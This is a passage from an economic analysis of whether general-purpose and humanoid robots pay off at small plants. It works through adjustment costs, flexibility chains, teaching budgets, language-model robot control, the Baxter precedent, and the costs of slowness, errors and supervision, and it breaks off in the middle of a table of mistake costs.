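Neighbouring firms could also share a robot directly. Two plants with four small tasks each would have 2,800 hours of work between them, the same as the invented plant. But the pooled robot saves only $1.43 an hour. If each move by truck cost $500, including setup time, the robot would have to work 350 hours at each stop to cover the move, which is almost nine weeks of single shifts. Small tasks that come up every day can't wait that long. The plants may also want the robot in the same weeks, for instance if both ship most of their goods before Christmas.

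For irregular work, a shared robot has to beat temporary staffing agencies, which already let employers share workers by sending them wherever demand peaks. Sankar puts the agencies' usual markup on warehouse wages at 40–55%, part of which pays for taxes and benefits. The workers travel to the site themselves and can often start the same day.

### Why firms keep workers when robots are cheaper

Suppose a robot costs $40,000 a year and does the work of an employee who costs $60,000. A plant needs one person's output for half the year and three people's output for the other half. The first robot is busy all year and saves $20,000. A second robot would be busy for only six months, so it would cost $40,000 to replace $30,000 of labour. The plant should buy one robot and hire two people for the busy season, even though a robot that is always busy costs a third less than a worker. If it could rent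 two more robots for those six months at half the yearly cost, it should do that instead of hiring.

Fornino and Manera, whose paper supplied the cost breakdown for welding robots, built a model of this choice. It has four main assumptions:

1. Workers and robots are perfect substitutes. The firm's output depends on Γ*L* + (1 − Γ)*uR*, where *L* is the number of workers, *R* the number of robots, *u* the share of robots in use, and Γ sets how productive a worker is compared with a robot.
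2. Robots are cheaper to run. Each one in use saves Ω = ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × *w* − *m*, which is the wages of the workers it replaces minus its own running cost.
3. Demand for each firm's product rises and falls unpredictably.
4. Firms can hire and dismiss workers immediately at no cost, but buying or selling *I* robots costs an extra (ψ ÷ 2) × *I*² on top of the price. This *adjustment cost* stands for installation, programming and removal.

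The first two assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to workers, since no part of the job needs a human. If adjusting the number of robots were free, the firm would buy and sell them as demand changed and employ no one. If demand never changed and robots never wore out, it would eventually install enough to do all the work. When demand is uncertain and adjustment is costly, the firm installs only as many robots as it expects to keep reasonably busy and hires people when demand peaks.

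There is also a limit on how many robots the firm will keep, however high demand goes:

*R*max = (1 ÷ δψ) × (Ω ÷ (ρ + δ) − *p*)

Here *p* is the price of a robot, δ is the rate at which robots wear out, and ρ is the rate at which the firm discounts future savings. The term Ω ÷ (ρ + δ) is the present value of the wages that a robot saves if it is always in use. A robot can't save more than that, even in a boom, which limits what the firm will pay to install and replace robots.

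The formula shows why price has a limited effect. If a robot's price is a fifth of its lifetime savings, cutting the price to zero would raise the limit by 25%, while halving the adjustment cost would double the limit. In the model, when adjustment costs are high enough, robots don't take over all the work even if they are free.

Fornino and Manera's example is Tesla's Model 3, which prompted Elon Musk's remark, quoted earlier, that humans are underrated. Tesla spent months trying to raise production through radical automation, but installing robots and adapting them to the tasks proved harder than expected. It hired thousands of people to work through its backlog of orders. The case fits the model in that Tesla could add workers faster than it could get robots working. But it isn't a clean test, because some of the tasks may have been too hard for the robots, whereas in the model a robot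 can do anything a worker can.

To estimate the size of these effects, Fornino and Manera fitted the model to 13 American manufacturing sectors, using data on robot adoption from 2010 to 2014. They then changed one factor at a time by 70%:

| Change of 70% | Fall in manufacturing employment |
|---|---|
| Lower robot prices | 0.11% |
| Lower adjustment costs | about 1% |
| Lower productivity of workers relative to robots | about 20% |

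Cheaper adjustment displaces about nine times as many workers as cheaper robots, though the effect is still small, at 1%. The figures allow for a fall in wages, which leads firms to keep some workers they would otherwise replace. Several changes together displace many more workers than the separate figures suggest, because each makes employment more sensitive to the others. In the published version of Fornino and Manera's paper, one more robot per thousand employees lowers employment by 0.01% to 0.12%, depending on why firms bought more robots.

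The model's estimate of adjustment costs is high largely because firms bought few extra robots when prices fell. But firms might also have held back because the robots of 2014 couldn't do the remaining work at any price, in which case the estimate would wrongly include some of that difficulty as a cost of adjustment. The welding figures give the estimate some independent support. They imply that adjustment costs about 3.0 times as much as the robot, compared with the model's ratio of 3.3 for the car industry. The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking, because a 70% change is far larger than any in the data.

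General-purpose robots matter in this model mainly because they could be easier to redeploy. Switching one to a new task would mean teaching it rather than building a new work cell. The robot could also move to another task in the same plant when orders for one product fall, but the model doesn't include this possibility because each of its robots does only one task. A robot that is slower than a person weakens the case for replacing workers, since it makes them relatively more productive. On this reasoning, halving the time it takes to move a robot to a new task might do more to replace labour than halving the robot's price.

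Workers lose some of their advantage over robots if the number of workers is also hard to adjust. When Fornino and Manera add the costs of hiring and dismissing people to their model, firms use more robots in the long run. In the invented plant, employees who fit small tasks around other duties are even more flexible, because the plant doesn't have to hire or dismiss anyone when the amount of work changes.

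### How much flexibility is worth buying

In 1939 George Stigler argued that a plant built for one steady level of output will make that output more cheaply than one designed to be "passably efficient" at anything from half that level to twice as much. Weiss (2001), in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*, turned this into a model in which a flexible plant has higher fixed costs, but its costs rise less steeply as output grows. The flexible plant becomes more attractive as the market grows because it can spread its fixed costs over more output. The pooled robot has the same cost structure, with a high yearly cost and little extra cost for each additional hour.

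Stigler and Weiss studied changes in how much a plant makes, while other researchers studied changes in what it makes. They often compared a line dedicated to one product with a *flexible manufacturing system*, a group of computer-controlled machines that can make several. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1991) reviewed these studies in *Flexibility and Performance* and found that neither option was better in general. In one model, the flexible system becomes more attractive when a firm introduces new products more often, and less attractive when interest rates or the volume of each part rise. General-purpose robots should similarly do best when product lives are short, batches are small and capital is cheap.

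A company can buy a machine that can do eight tasks and still organise the work so that it does only two. Suarez and colleagues describe General Motors' experience with flexible automation in the 1980s as largely disappointing, and cite an earlier comparison in which American firms made less use of their flexible systems than Japanese firms did. A company can also get flexibility from workers with broad skills, as the invented plant does now.

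However, a plant may not need every machine to do everything. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, studied car factories, which had to choose their tooling one to three years ahead, when sales forecasts were typically wrong by about 40%. Their simplest example has two car models and two plants that can each make 100 cars. Demand for each model is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If each plant makes only one model, expected sales are 167 cars and the plants run at 83% of capacity. If both plants can make both models, a plant with spare capacity can make more of the model in higher demand, so expected sales rise to 178 cars and capacity use to 89%.

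Jordan and Graves then simulated ten plants and ten models, with an average demand of 100 for each model. When each plant could make only one model, expected sales were 853. When every plant could make all ten, which takes 90 additional pairings of a plant with a model, expected sales rose to 954. But ten additional pairings, which let each plant make two models, gave more than 95% of that improvement.

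The ten pairings have to form a chain. Plant 1 makes models A and J, plant 2 makes B and A, plant 3 makes C and B, and so on round the circle. Suppose A sells well and B sells badly. Plant 2 can switch some of its capacity from B to A. If C sells badly instead, plant 3 can make more of B, which frees plant 2 to make more of A. Spare capacity can move along the chain even between plants that have no model in common. Five separate pairs of plants would have just as many pairings, but a pair with too many orders couldn't use spare capacity from the other four pairs.

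For a factory with ten robots and ten large tasks, the equivalent would be to prepare each robot for two tasks, arranged in a chain. That takes 20 combinations of robot and task, instead of the 100 needed to prepare every robot for every task. Developers can copy a learned skill between robots of the same design, so the saving would come mostly from tools, testing and floor layout. Robots that could each do two tasks might then cope with most changes in demand, which is much easier to achieve than robots that can do everything a person can. Jordan and Graves's calculation doesn't count time lost switching between products, so the benefit in a real factory would be somewhat smaller.

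Chaining reduces the range of tasks each robot needs, but only at sites with enough work for many robots. The invented plant has work for one robot at most, and that robot needs all eight tasks to pay for itself, because two would fill only 700 hours a year. A single robot at a small site has to be able to do nearly all the tasks, and when two come up at once, only the employees who used to do them can take the second.

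## The cost of teaching a robot a new task

The hypothetical plant can spend only $2,500 over five years on teaching a purchased Digit each task before the robot stops saving money. That would pay for 25 hours of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour, or 83 hours of a plant worker's time at $30.

Like integration costs, teaching costs are tied to one task, and the plant loses the money when that task ends. If two engineers needed three weeks for each task, they would cost $24,000 per task and $192,000 for all eight, so the plant would be paying for eight engineering projects even after buying a general-purpose robot. Short product lives also shrink the budget for each round of teaching. A plant that changes its casing every year has to teach that task five times in five years, with $500 for each round.

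The budget grows quickly if the robot has more work or costs less. The table assumes tasks of 350 hours a year and enough time in the robot's schedule to do them all:

| Robot price and number of tasks | Five-year saving before teaching | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000, 8 tasks | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| $200,000, 10 tasks | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| $200,000, 12 tasks | $230,000 | $19,200 |
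| $20,000, 8 tasks | $200,000 | $25,000 |

If a thousand plants share the cost of teaching a robot a common task such as stacking cartons, a developer can spend up to $2.5 million on it, minus the cost of adjusting the robot to each plant's conveyor and pallets. But only one plant makes this particular casing, so it may have to pay the full cost of teaching a robot to fit the casing's feet.

### Ways to teach a task

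The quickest method is hand-guided programming, in which a worker leads the arm through the movement while the robot stores the positions. Esben Østergaard, co-founder of the Danish robot maker Universal Robots, told the trade magazine Machine Design that unpacking such an arm, mounting it and programming a first simple task typically takes less than an hour. That would use only a small part of the $2,500. However, the robot still follows a stored route, so the plant still needs trays and feeders.

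Demonstrations can teach a robot to handle parts that aren't always in the same position. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone steers the robot through the task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. Because the part lies a little differently each time, the model can learn how to adjust the movement to the camera image. The roboticist had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but robots learned to do both with cameras and more demonstrations.

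Recording the demonstrations may be a small part of the cost. If a worker gives 300 one-minute demonstrations and spends a minute resetting the parts after each, the recording takes ten hours and costs $300 in wages. The plant also needs equipment for steering the robot, computing time, and someone who can train the model, find out why it fails and decide which examples are missing. Three days of that person's time would use up the rest of the budget.

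Fine-tuning a pretrained model reduces the number of demonstrations needed to teach a robot a new task, because the model has already learned from other tasks. Google researchers built an early model of this kind in 2023 by training a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot models, reported in 2025 that one to 20 hours of data had been enough to adapt its π0 model to a variety of tasks. Google DeepMind said the same year that a version of its Gemini Robotics model could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations.

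If each hour of recording requires an hour of resetting, 20 hours of data would cost $1,200 in wages, about half the budget. The developers obtained these results with their own experts and equipment, so a small plant would probably need more time. But the figures are from 2025, and the models have improved since then. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists faster learning as one aim of the model Google DeepMind released in November 2026.

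A robot can also improve through *reinforcement learning*. It tries the task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and the software makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. This can teach it to work faster than the person who demonstrated the task, or to recover from mistakes that the demonstrations didn't include. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that practice had more than doubled its robots' output on some difficult tasks. But someone has to pick up the parts the robot drops. If a worker earning $30 an hour stayed beside it for 80 hours of practice, the wages alone would cost $2,400.

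Practice in simulation avoids that expense. Figure used simulation and more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to train the part of its Helix 02 model that controls balance and whole-body movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the resulting network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. No plant could afford to collect 1,000 hours of data for one small task, but the robot can use the same controller for every task.

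The cheapest way to teach a robot a new task is to give it a plain instruction, which requires no new data. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a general AI model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the testers added a hint about where to hold it, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. A plant worker could give such a correction in a few seconds, if the robot already had the skill to follow it.

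### Robotera's six months at a postal centre

Much work can remain after a robot has learned a task in the laboratory. In tests at the Chinese robot maker Robotera in Beijing, the company's robot moved parcels from a pile to a conveyor at about 600 an hour. In November 2025 Robotera's staff began working at a China Post centre in Shenzhen, where the robot's rate fell at one point to about 100 an hour, 虎嗅网 reports.

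The laboratory had steady lighting and fairly regular parcels. The postal centre was dim at night, with reflections, and its conveyors brought thousands of soft bags, boxes and oddly shaped parcels. The robots also lost their connection or stopped. They worked mainly from 7 p.m. to 2 a.m., while staff watched them and restarted any that stopped. During the day, the staff adjusted the equipment, collected data and trained the models.

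The robots' rate reached about 900 parcels an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May. People at the centre average a little over 1,000, and the fastest manage about 1,200. The robots had caught up with skilled workers on quantity at a real site with varied objects, which is strong evidence that further teaching can overcome a poor start.

The project's cost is unknown because Robotera has not published its engineers' hours. If three engineers each spent 1,000 hours on it at an assumed $40 an hour, their time would cost $120,000, or $20,000 for each of the six robots that 虎嗅网 describes at the site. That is eight times the hypothetical plant's budget for a task, and it excludes the wages of the people who sorted the parcels the robots couldn't yet handle.

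Robotera can afford this better than the plant because parcel sorting is a large task that many sites need. By the end of May it had more than a hundred robots in over ten logistics centres. Shared among a hundred robots, the same $120,000 comes to $1,200 each. The calculation depends on how much tuning each new centre needs, which 虎嗅网 doesn't report. The first six months were mostly a one-time development cost if the second centre took two weeks, but an integration cost likely to be repeated at each new centre if it took another six months.

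### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure tested whether a robot can apply its training in a new place. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots ran Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour.

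The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. 박정환 (2026) describes the rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test's toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the tasks. It gave no credit for partly finished work and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It also set time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

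To measure the value of the human recordings, Figure trained a second set of models without them. It used the same design, the same task demonstrations and the same tests. The results were:

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Collecting toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
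| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure states the lower total as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%. The difference is large either way, and the human recordings probably caused it, because only the pretraining changed. None of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, so the model had probably learned something about handling objects in general.

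The cost of teaching a robot a new task depends partly on generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called this the biggest challenge in robotics. Plants can share little of the cost if each has to collect its own demonstrations of carton stacking, but if a model taught elsewhere works on arrival, even some of the time, each plant only has to pay for the remaining corrections.

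However, the robots learned no new tasks in the homes. Figure had already taught them to fold towels, collect toys and make beds, using demonstrations recorded elsewhere, and it trained a separate version of the model for each task. A robot with these skills would still have to learn to fit rubber feet at the invented plant.

Figure also reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as Helix 02 to reach a similar success rate, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it was tested. Halving the data would help a plant where teaching a task costs $5,000, but not one where it costs $24,000. Engineers would still spend about as much time on testing and corrections.

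Pretraining moves part of the teaching cost from the plant to the developer. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix. Recovering that sum from 100,000 robots would take $35,000 per robot, or $7,000 a year over five years, which is more than the $4,000 a year that the invented plant saves. With a million robots, it would take $700 a year per robot. Pretraining on this scale therefore needs either a very large market or investors willing to wait for one.

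### Language models that steer robots

General language models, such as those behind chatbots, may not need most of the lessons. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can steer a robot arm from camera images by specifying exactly where the gripper should move. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, it produced a remarkably good painting.

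Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test in simulation. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. For each task, the model received a short goal and five practice episodes, and it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

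GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With five practice runs and no human demonstrations, Astra completed all ten episodes of the conveyor task, the closest to the work in the invented plant. The plant's cost of teaching such a task could therefore be close to zero.

The results varied widely between tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In the test described by 新智元, language models were better than a dedicated robot model at following instructions but worse at work such as opening doors and pouring. At the invented plant, a model that fits parts onto carts might not be able to fold leaflets. Friction and soft materials are hard to simulate, so some skills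 may not carry over to a real robot.

The cost also depends on how the robot is controlled. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. That controller still costs money to develop, although it can be used for many tasks.

The main problem at present is the cost of running a language model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use, or $230 an hour. At that rate, using the model to steer a robot through one of the plant's 350-hour tasks would avoid the one-time cost of teaching the robot, but it would cost $80,500 a year, compared with $10,500 for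 the worker.

Playground, which ranks robot-control models, expects rapid improvement. If the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. That is still $240 an hour, because the projection assumes the model improves only by failing less often. A plant would also need cheaper computing. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks.

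Easier work costs less per attempt but can still be expensive. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. On a test of choosing the right object, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, while a worker who does a comparable job in one minute costs 50 cents.

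A plant may therefore gain more by using the language model to set up a robot than to control it. The model could write the control program or prepare the training data once, and a smaller, faster model could then do the daily work. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulations and training data. Using the model to record demonstrations is less promising, since 100 demonstrations would cost $1,200 at the projected $12 each, compared with $100 for a person who needs two minutes for each.

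AI could save a lot of engineering time. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees who weren't robotics experts to do a series of tasks with a four-legged robot. Its best model at the time could not do them alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the people had completed. If AI could do most of an engineer's 25 hours of programming and diagnosis, the $2,500 budget would look much less restrictive. AI could not shorten the trial runs in the same way, because a robot has to fit a few hundred feet before anyone knows how often it fails.

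### Baxter and collaborative robots

Rethink Robotics, an American company, made manufacturers a similar promise when it launched Baxter in 2012. Its founder was Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about humanoids appeared in the first section. Baxter had two arms, a screen with animated eyes and a starting price of about $22,000. A worker could teach it by moving its arms and pressing a few buttons, and it could work near people without a fence. Rethink hoped that small manufacturers would use it for simple jobs without hiring an integrator.

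Rethink sold too few robots to survive. Baxter was slow, and the springs in its joints made it safer around people but less precise. A factory gained little from being able to teach a robot quickly if the robot then couldn't place parts accurately enough or keep up with the line. Many Baxters went to universities, where researchers valued a cheap and safe robot more than a fast one. Rethink released a more precise one-armed robot, Sawyer, in 2015, but closed in October 2018 after a planned sale of the company fell through.

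Collaborative robots, the wider category to which Baxter belonged, did much better. They are arms that limit their force or speed so that they can work near people. *High-Mix/Low-Volume Manufacturers Are a Sweet Spot for Collaborative Robots*, from the American standards institute NIST, says they need little programming, tolerate some variation in the position of parts and can move to where the work is. They reduce the need for custom fixtures and can also reduce the programming, setup and guarding that account for much of the price of a conventional cell.

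They could make a difference to small tasks. If the arm, gripper and a simple fixture together cost an assumed $50,000, the simplest test from the section on robot cells would require 333 hours of work a year instead of 693, and each of the invented plant's eight tasks would just pass. Requiring a 15% return over five years would raise the threshold to 497 hours, and none of the tasks would pass.

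An hour of setup is the best case. NIST warns that small manufacturers may have no programmer, that some applications still need cages or scanners, and that without a clearly defined goal, integration can become a continuing expense. Collaborative robots are also often slower than standard ones and carry less. They made up 10.5% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The share may have grown since, but in 2023, after about fifteen years on the market, easily programmed robots had not replaced most conventional arms or most manual work.

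General-purpose robots now use learned models that can adjust to unfamiliar objects and recover from some mistakes, which overcomes one of Baxter's main limitations. Baxter could find a part with a camera, but it had no comparable models. A plant can also improve the newer robots by adding data, as Robotera did, whereas teaching Baxter could not overcome the physical limits of the springs in its joints.

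The other causes of Baxter's failure still apply. A short first lesson doesn't show how long a robot will take to reach production speed, as the fall from 600 parcels an hour to 100 illustrates. Grippers and hands still limit which tasks a robot can do. A robot's maker also still needs enough sales to stay in business, and this matters more to customers now than it did in 2018. A factory could keep using a Baxter after Rethink closed, at least until the robot broke. A robot that depends on its maker's servers or a rented language model could stop working when the service ends, and the factory would lose everything it had spent on teaching it.

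## Speed, errors and supervision

A robot that has learned a task may still do it more slowly than a person, get some of it wrong and need help several times a day. It can be worth having anyway, if the acceptable work it does costs less than a person's. The employer can put all its weaknesses into one sum:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (robot's yearly cost + supervision + cost of errors) ÷ human-equivalent hours delivered a year

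A *human-equivalent hour* is the work a person does in one hour. A robot working at half a person's speed has to run for two hours to deliver one, and work that somebody has to redo doesn't count. Supervision includes the time people spend watching, correcting, restarting or steering the robot. The cost of errors covers only the spoiled parts, stoppages and complaints beyond those a person would have caused. The robot's work is passable if the resulting cost per human-equivalent hour is below the fully loaded labour cost, which is $30 in the invented plant.

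A robot's useful output depends on its speed multiplied by its success rate. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence taught robots to do household tasks such as peeling an orange. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that almost all the tasks took the robot four to ten times as long as a person, and that it succeeded 52% of the time. At a quarter of human speed, the fast end of that range, this success rate gives 13% of a person's output. A Digit that performed like this for 6,200 hours a year would cost about $99 per human-equivalent hour, excluding the cost of people helping it or cleaning up after it.

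### When slowness costs little

An idle robot costs almost as much as a busy one, so a slow robot adds little cost if the plant has spare robot hours. A purchased Digit costs about $80,000 a year. At human speed, it would finish the plant's eight tasks in 2,800 hours, which works out to $28.57 an hour. At half speed, it would need 5,600 hours, which is still within the 6,200 hours a year that Agility assumes. The plant would pay the same $80,000 for the same work, plus about 50 cents of extra electricity per human-equivalent hour.

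Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes two humanoids to do the work of one person, which amounts to half human speed. Working at half speed doubles the cost of the work only if the robot is already busy every hour it can run, because a robot with idle time can use some of it to catch up.

Below a certain speed, a robot can't do enough work in a year to cover its cost. The table assumes 6,200 running hours a year and a site with enough work to fill them. It compares Digit with the equally capable $20,000 robot imagined earlier, which would cost $44,000 a year.

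| Speed compared with a person | Human-equivalent hours a year | Cost of each with Digit | Cost of each with the $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,200 | $12.90 | $7.10 |
| 50% | 3,100 | $25.81 | $14.19 |
| 30% | 1,860 | $43.01 | $23.66 |
| 20% | 1,240 | $64.52 | $35.48 |
| 10% | 620 | $129.03 | $70.97 |

Digit breaks even with $30 labour at 43% of human speed, and the cheaper robot does so at 24%. A robot with a lower price can therefore be considerably slower and still break even.

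Current robots are mostly below Digit's threshold. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. But they argue that speed isn't the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Over a seven-day week, that is 3.5 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week works, so the robot can match that person's output if it is up to 3.5 times slower. If it is ten times slower, it produces only 35% as much. Matching a person's output also doesn't guarantee matching their cost. At a third of human speed, a Digit would cost about $39 per human-equivalent hour.

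The half-speed robot in the invented plant would also be hard to schedule. Its 5,600 hours of work, spread over 250 working days, come to 22.4 hours a day. Digit 5 needs nine minutes of charging after every 90 minutes of work, so it could work at most 21.8 hours a day and would need to work some weekends. It could finish only two of the eight tasks during the eight-hour shift, leaving the other six for the evening and night. A robot working at human speed could finish five during the shift.

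The extra hours may wear the robot out sooner. If a Digit lasted 20,000 hours, the minimum Agility is reportedly aiming for, one working at half speed would need replacing after about three and a half years. Each human-equivalent hour would then cost nearly $35. A full-speed robot would run for only 14,000 hours in five years, so it would last the whole period.

Some robots also have to stop to cool down. Understanding AI quotes an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said in July 2026 that operators of Unitree's G1 could get 5 to 15 minutes of work from it before it needed a 10-minute break. On that schedule, a G1 works 33% to 60% of the time, so even if it moved as fast as a person, it would deliver at most 60% of a person's output.

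### When somebody has to wait

Slowness becomes expensive when it holds up a machine or another worker. A task that takes a person *T* hours a year takes a robot *T* ÷ *s*, where *s* is its speed compared with a person. Anyone who has to wait for the robot therefore loses an extra

*T* × (1 ÷ *s* − 1) hours a year

Suppose a packer in the invented plant can't start until each kit of parts is ready. Collecting the kits takes a person 350 hours a year. A half-speed robot would make the packer wait an extra 350 hours a year, which would cost $10,500 and wipe out the plant's savings on the task. At 30% of human speed, the extra wait would be 817 hours, at a cost of $24,500. If the robot collected the kits the night before, the packer wouldn't have to wait.

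The robot's slower speed is harder to work around at the drilling machine. If a person takes 20 seconds to change the part and the machine drills for 40, the machine finishes 60 parts an hour. A half-speed robot takes 40 seconds to change the part, which cuts output to 45 an hour. To make the same number of parts, the machine has to run for 1,400 hours a year instead of 1,050. The extra 350 hours cost nothing if the machine would otherwise stand idle in the evening. If the plant needs the machine for other products and values machine time at an assumed $20 an hour, they cost $7,000 a year, more than the $4,000 the plant saves by using the robot for all eight tasks.

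The same robot can be fast enough for one customer and too slow for another. Understanding AI's reporter visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China in May 2026, where a robot from the company Galbot took boxes from shelves and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers. It needed around 40 seconds per item, though Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. A courier collecting four items would wait almost three minutes. That may be acceptable at night, when there are few orders and the warehouse would otherwise need a worker on shift to fetch them, but couriers would queue at busy times.

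### How much help the plant can afford

The plant's $4,000 margin pays for about 133 hours of an employee's time a year. That is less than three minutes for each human-equivalent hour of work, or less than a minute and a half for each hour that a half-speed robot runs. The same $4,000 must also cover teaching the robot its tasks.

To see what this means for reliability, suppose each piece of work takes a person one minute, so the eight tasks consist of 168,000 pieces a year. Suppose also that each failure takes up five minutes of an employee's time, including the walk to the robot and back.

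| Pieces completed without help | Failures a year | Employee hours | Cost of help | Plant's yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8,400 | 700 | $21,000 | −$17,000 |
| 96% | 6,720 | 560 | $16,800 | −$12,800 |
| 98% | 3,360 | 280 | $8,400 | −$4,400 |
| 99% | 1,680 | 140 | $4,200 | −$200 |
| 99.9% | 168 | 14 | $420 | $3,580 |

With a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100, paying for help would use up the whole margin, mostly because the margin is so thin. A site with twelve such tasks would save $46,000 a year before paying for help, and could still gain about $20,800 with a robot that succeeded only 96% of the time.

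The table also assumes that a person has to deal with every failure. A robot that notices its mistake may be able to try again, or put the part aside and carry on. A robot from Dyna Robotics, an American company, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60% of human speed. Rivière and Denain report that, by the company's count, 99.4% of the folds succeeded and nobody had to intervene. About five napkins presumably came out badly folded, but they didn't stop the robot.

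A failure that stops the robot matters most when the building is empty. The half-speed robot would spend about 14 hours of each working day outside the shift. If it got stuck at random, after ten hours on average, it would work for only about 7.5 of those 14 hours and then stand still until morning. It handles 300 pieces in ten hours, so with one serious failure in every 300 pieces, the plant would lose nearly half of each night's work. With 100 hours between stoppages on average, the robot would work for about 13 of the 14 hours. A slow robot therefore needs to be more reliable than a fast one, because it depends on the hours when nobody is there to free it.

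### Remote control and supervision of many robots

A company can also have someone elsewhere help the robot, most directly by remote control. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, points out that remote control takes almost all of one person's attention, so every robot needs its own operator.

Full-time remote control can't save money at the invented plant. An operator who costs $30 an hour would raise the cost of a full-speed robot from $28.57 to $58.57 per human-equivalent hour. Even an operator in another country who costs $5 an hour would raise the cost to $33.57. Remote control can still make sense where the work is dangerous, or as a temporary way to collect training data.

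Edwards prefers robots that mostly run on their own, with people stepping in only when something unusual happens, and says one person can supervise 50 or more robots this way. The article gives no data to support this claim, and Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells such systems for handling parcels.

The arithmetic makes the claim plausible for some work. A supervisor with 50 robots has 1.2 minutes an hour for each. If every robot does one piece of work a minute and a remote correction takes one minute, the robots must complete at least 98% of the work unaided, and at that rate the supervisor is always busy. At 99%, the supervisor is busy half the time, and a robot that needs help waits about a minute for it. Parcel robots suit this arrangement because a typical problem is an image the software can't interpret, which a person can fix by marking where to grip.

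At that ratio, supervision costs 60 cents per robot hour, or $1,680 a year for a full-speed robot with 2,800 hours of work. A half-speed robot would take twice as many hours, so supervising it would cost $3,360, most of the plant's $4,000 margin. Supervision would stay within that margin only if each supervisor looked after at least 21 full-speed robots or 42 half-speed ones. The plant has only one robot, so it would have to buy supervision from a company that serves many sites, and its own employees would still have to retrieve dropped parts.

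Robots that already do paid work differ in how often they need human help. Unexpected situations are far less common at a warehouse shelf than in an office. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stores goods, calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled robots clean offices and campuses, reported running eight-hour shifts over six months but said that many unusual situations required remote control.

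Software could take over some of the supervision. Anthropic tested whether general AI models could monitor a trained robot controller and reject movements that were about to fail. Newer models were better at this than older ones, but even with the best models, the controller did slightly worse overall than it did alone, because they sometimes interfered with movements that would have worked. The strongest models did help with tasks the controller couldn't do alone. A plant might therefore use a model only for the difficult parts of a job, if running it costs less than the few minutes of human attention it saves.

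### What a mistake costs

The mistakes of two robots with the same success rate can cost very different amounts, because some mistakes take seconds to fix and others reach a customer. The table ranks the plant's eight tasks roughly by the cost of their likely mistakes, from lowest to highest. The ranking is a judgement and might differ at another plant.

| Task | A likely mistake | What follows |
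|---|---|---|
| Folding leaflets into boxes | A creased leaflet | Somebody folds another one |
| Emptying delivered cartons | A dropped item | Somebody picks it up |
| Fitting rubber feet | A loose foot | A few seconds of rework, if the next worker notices |
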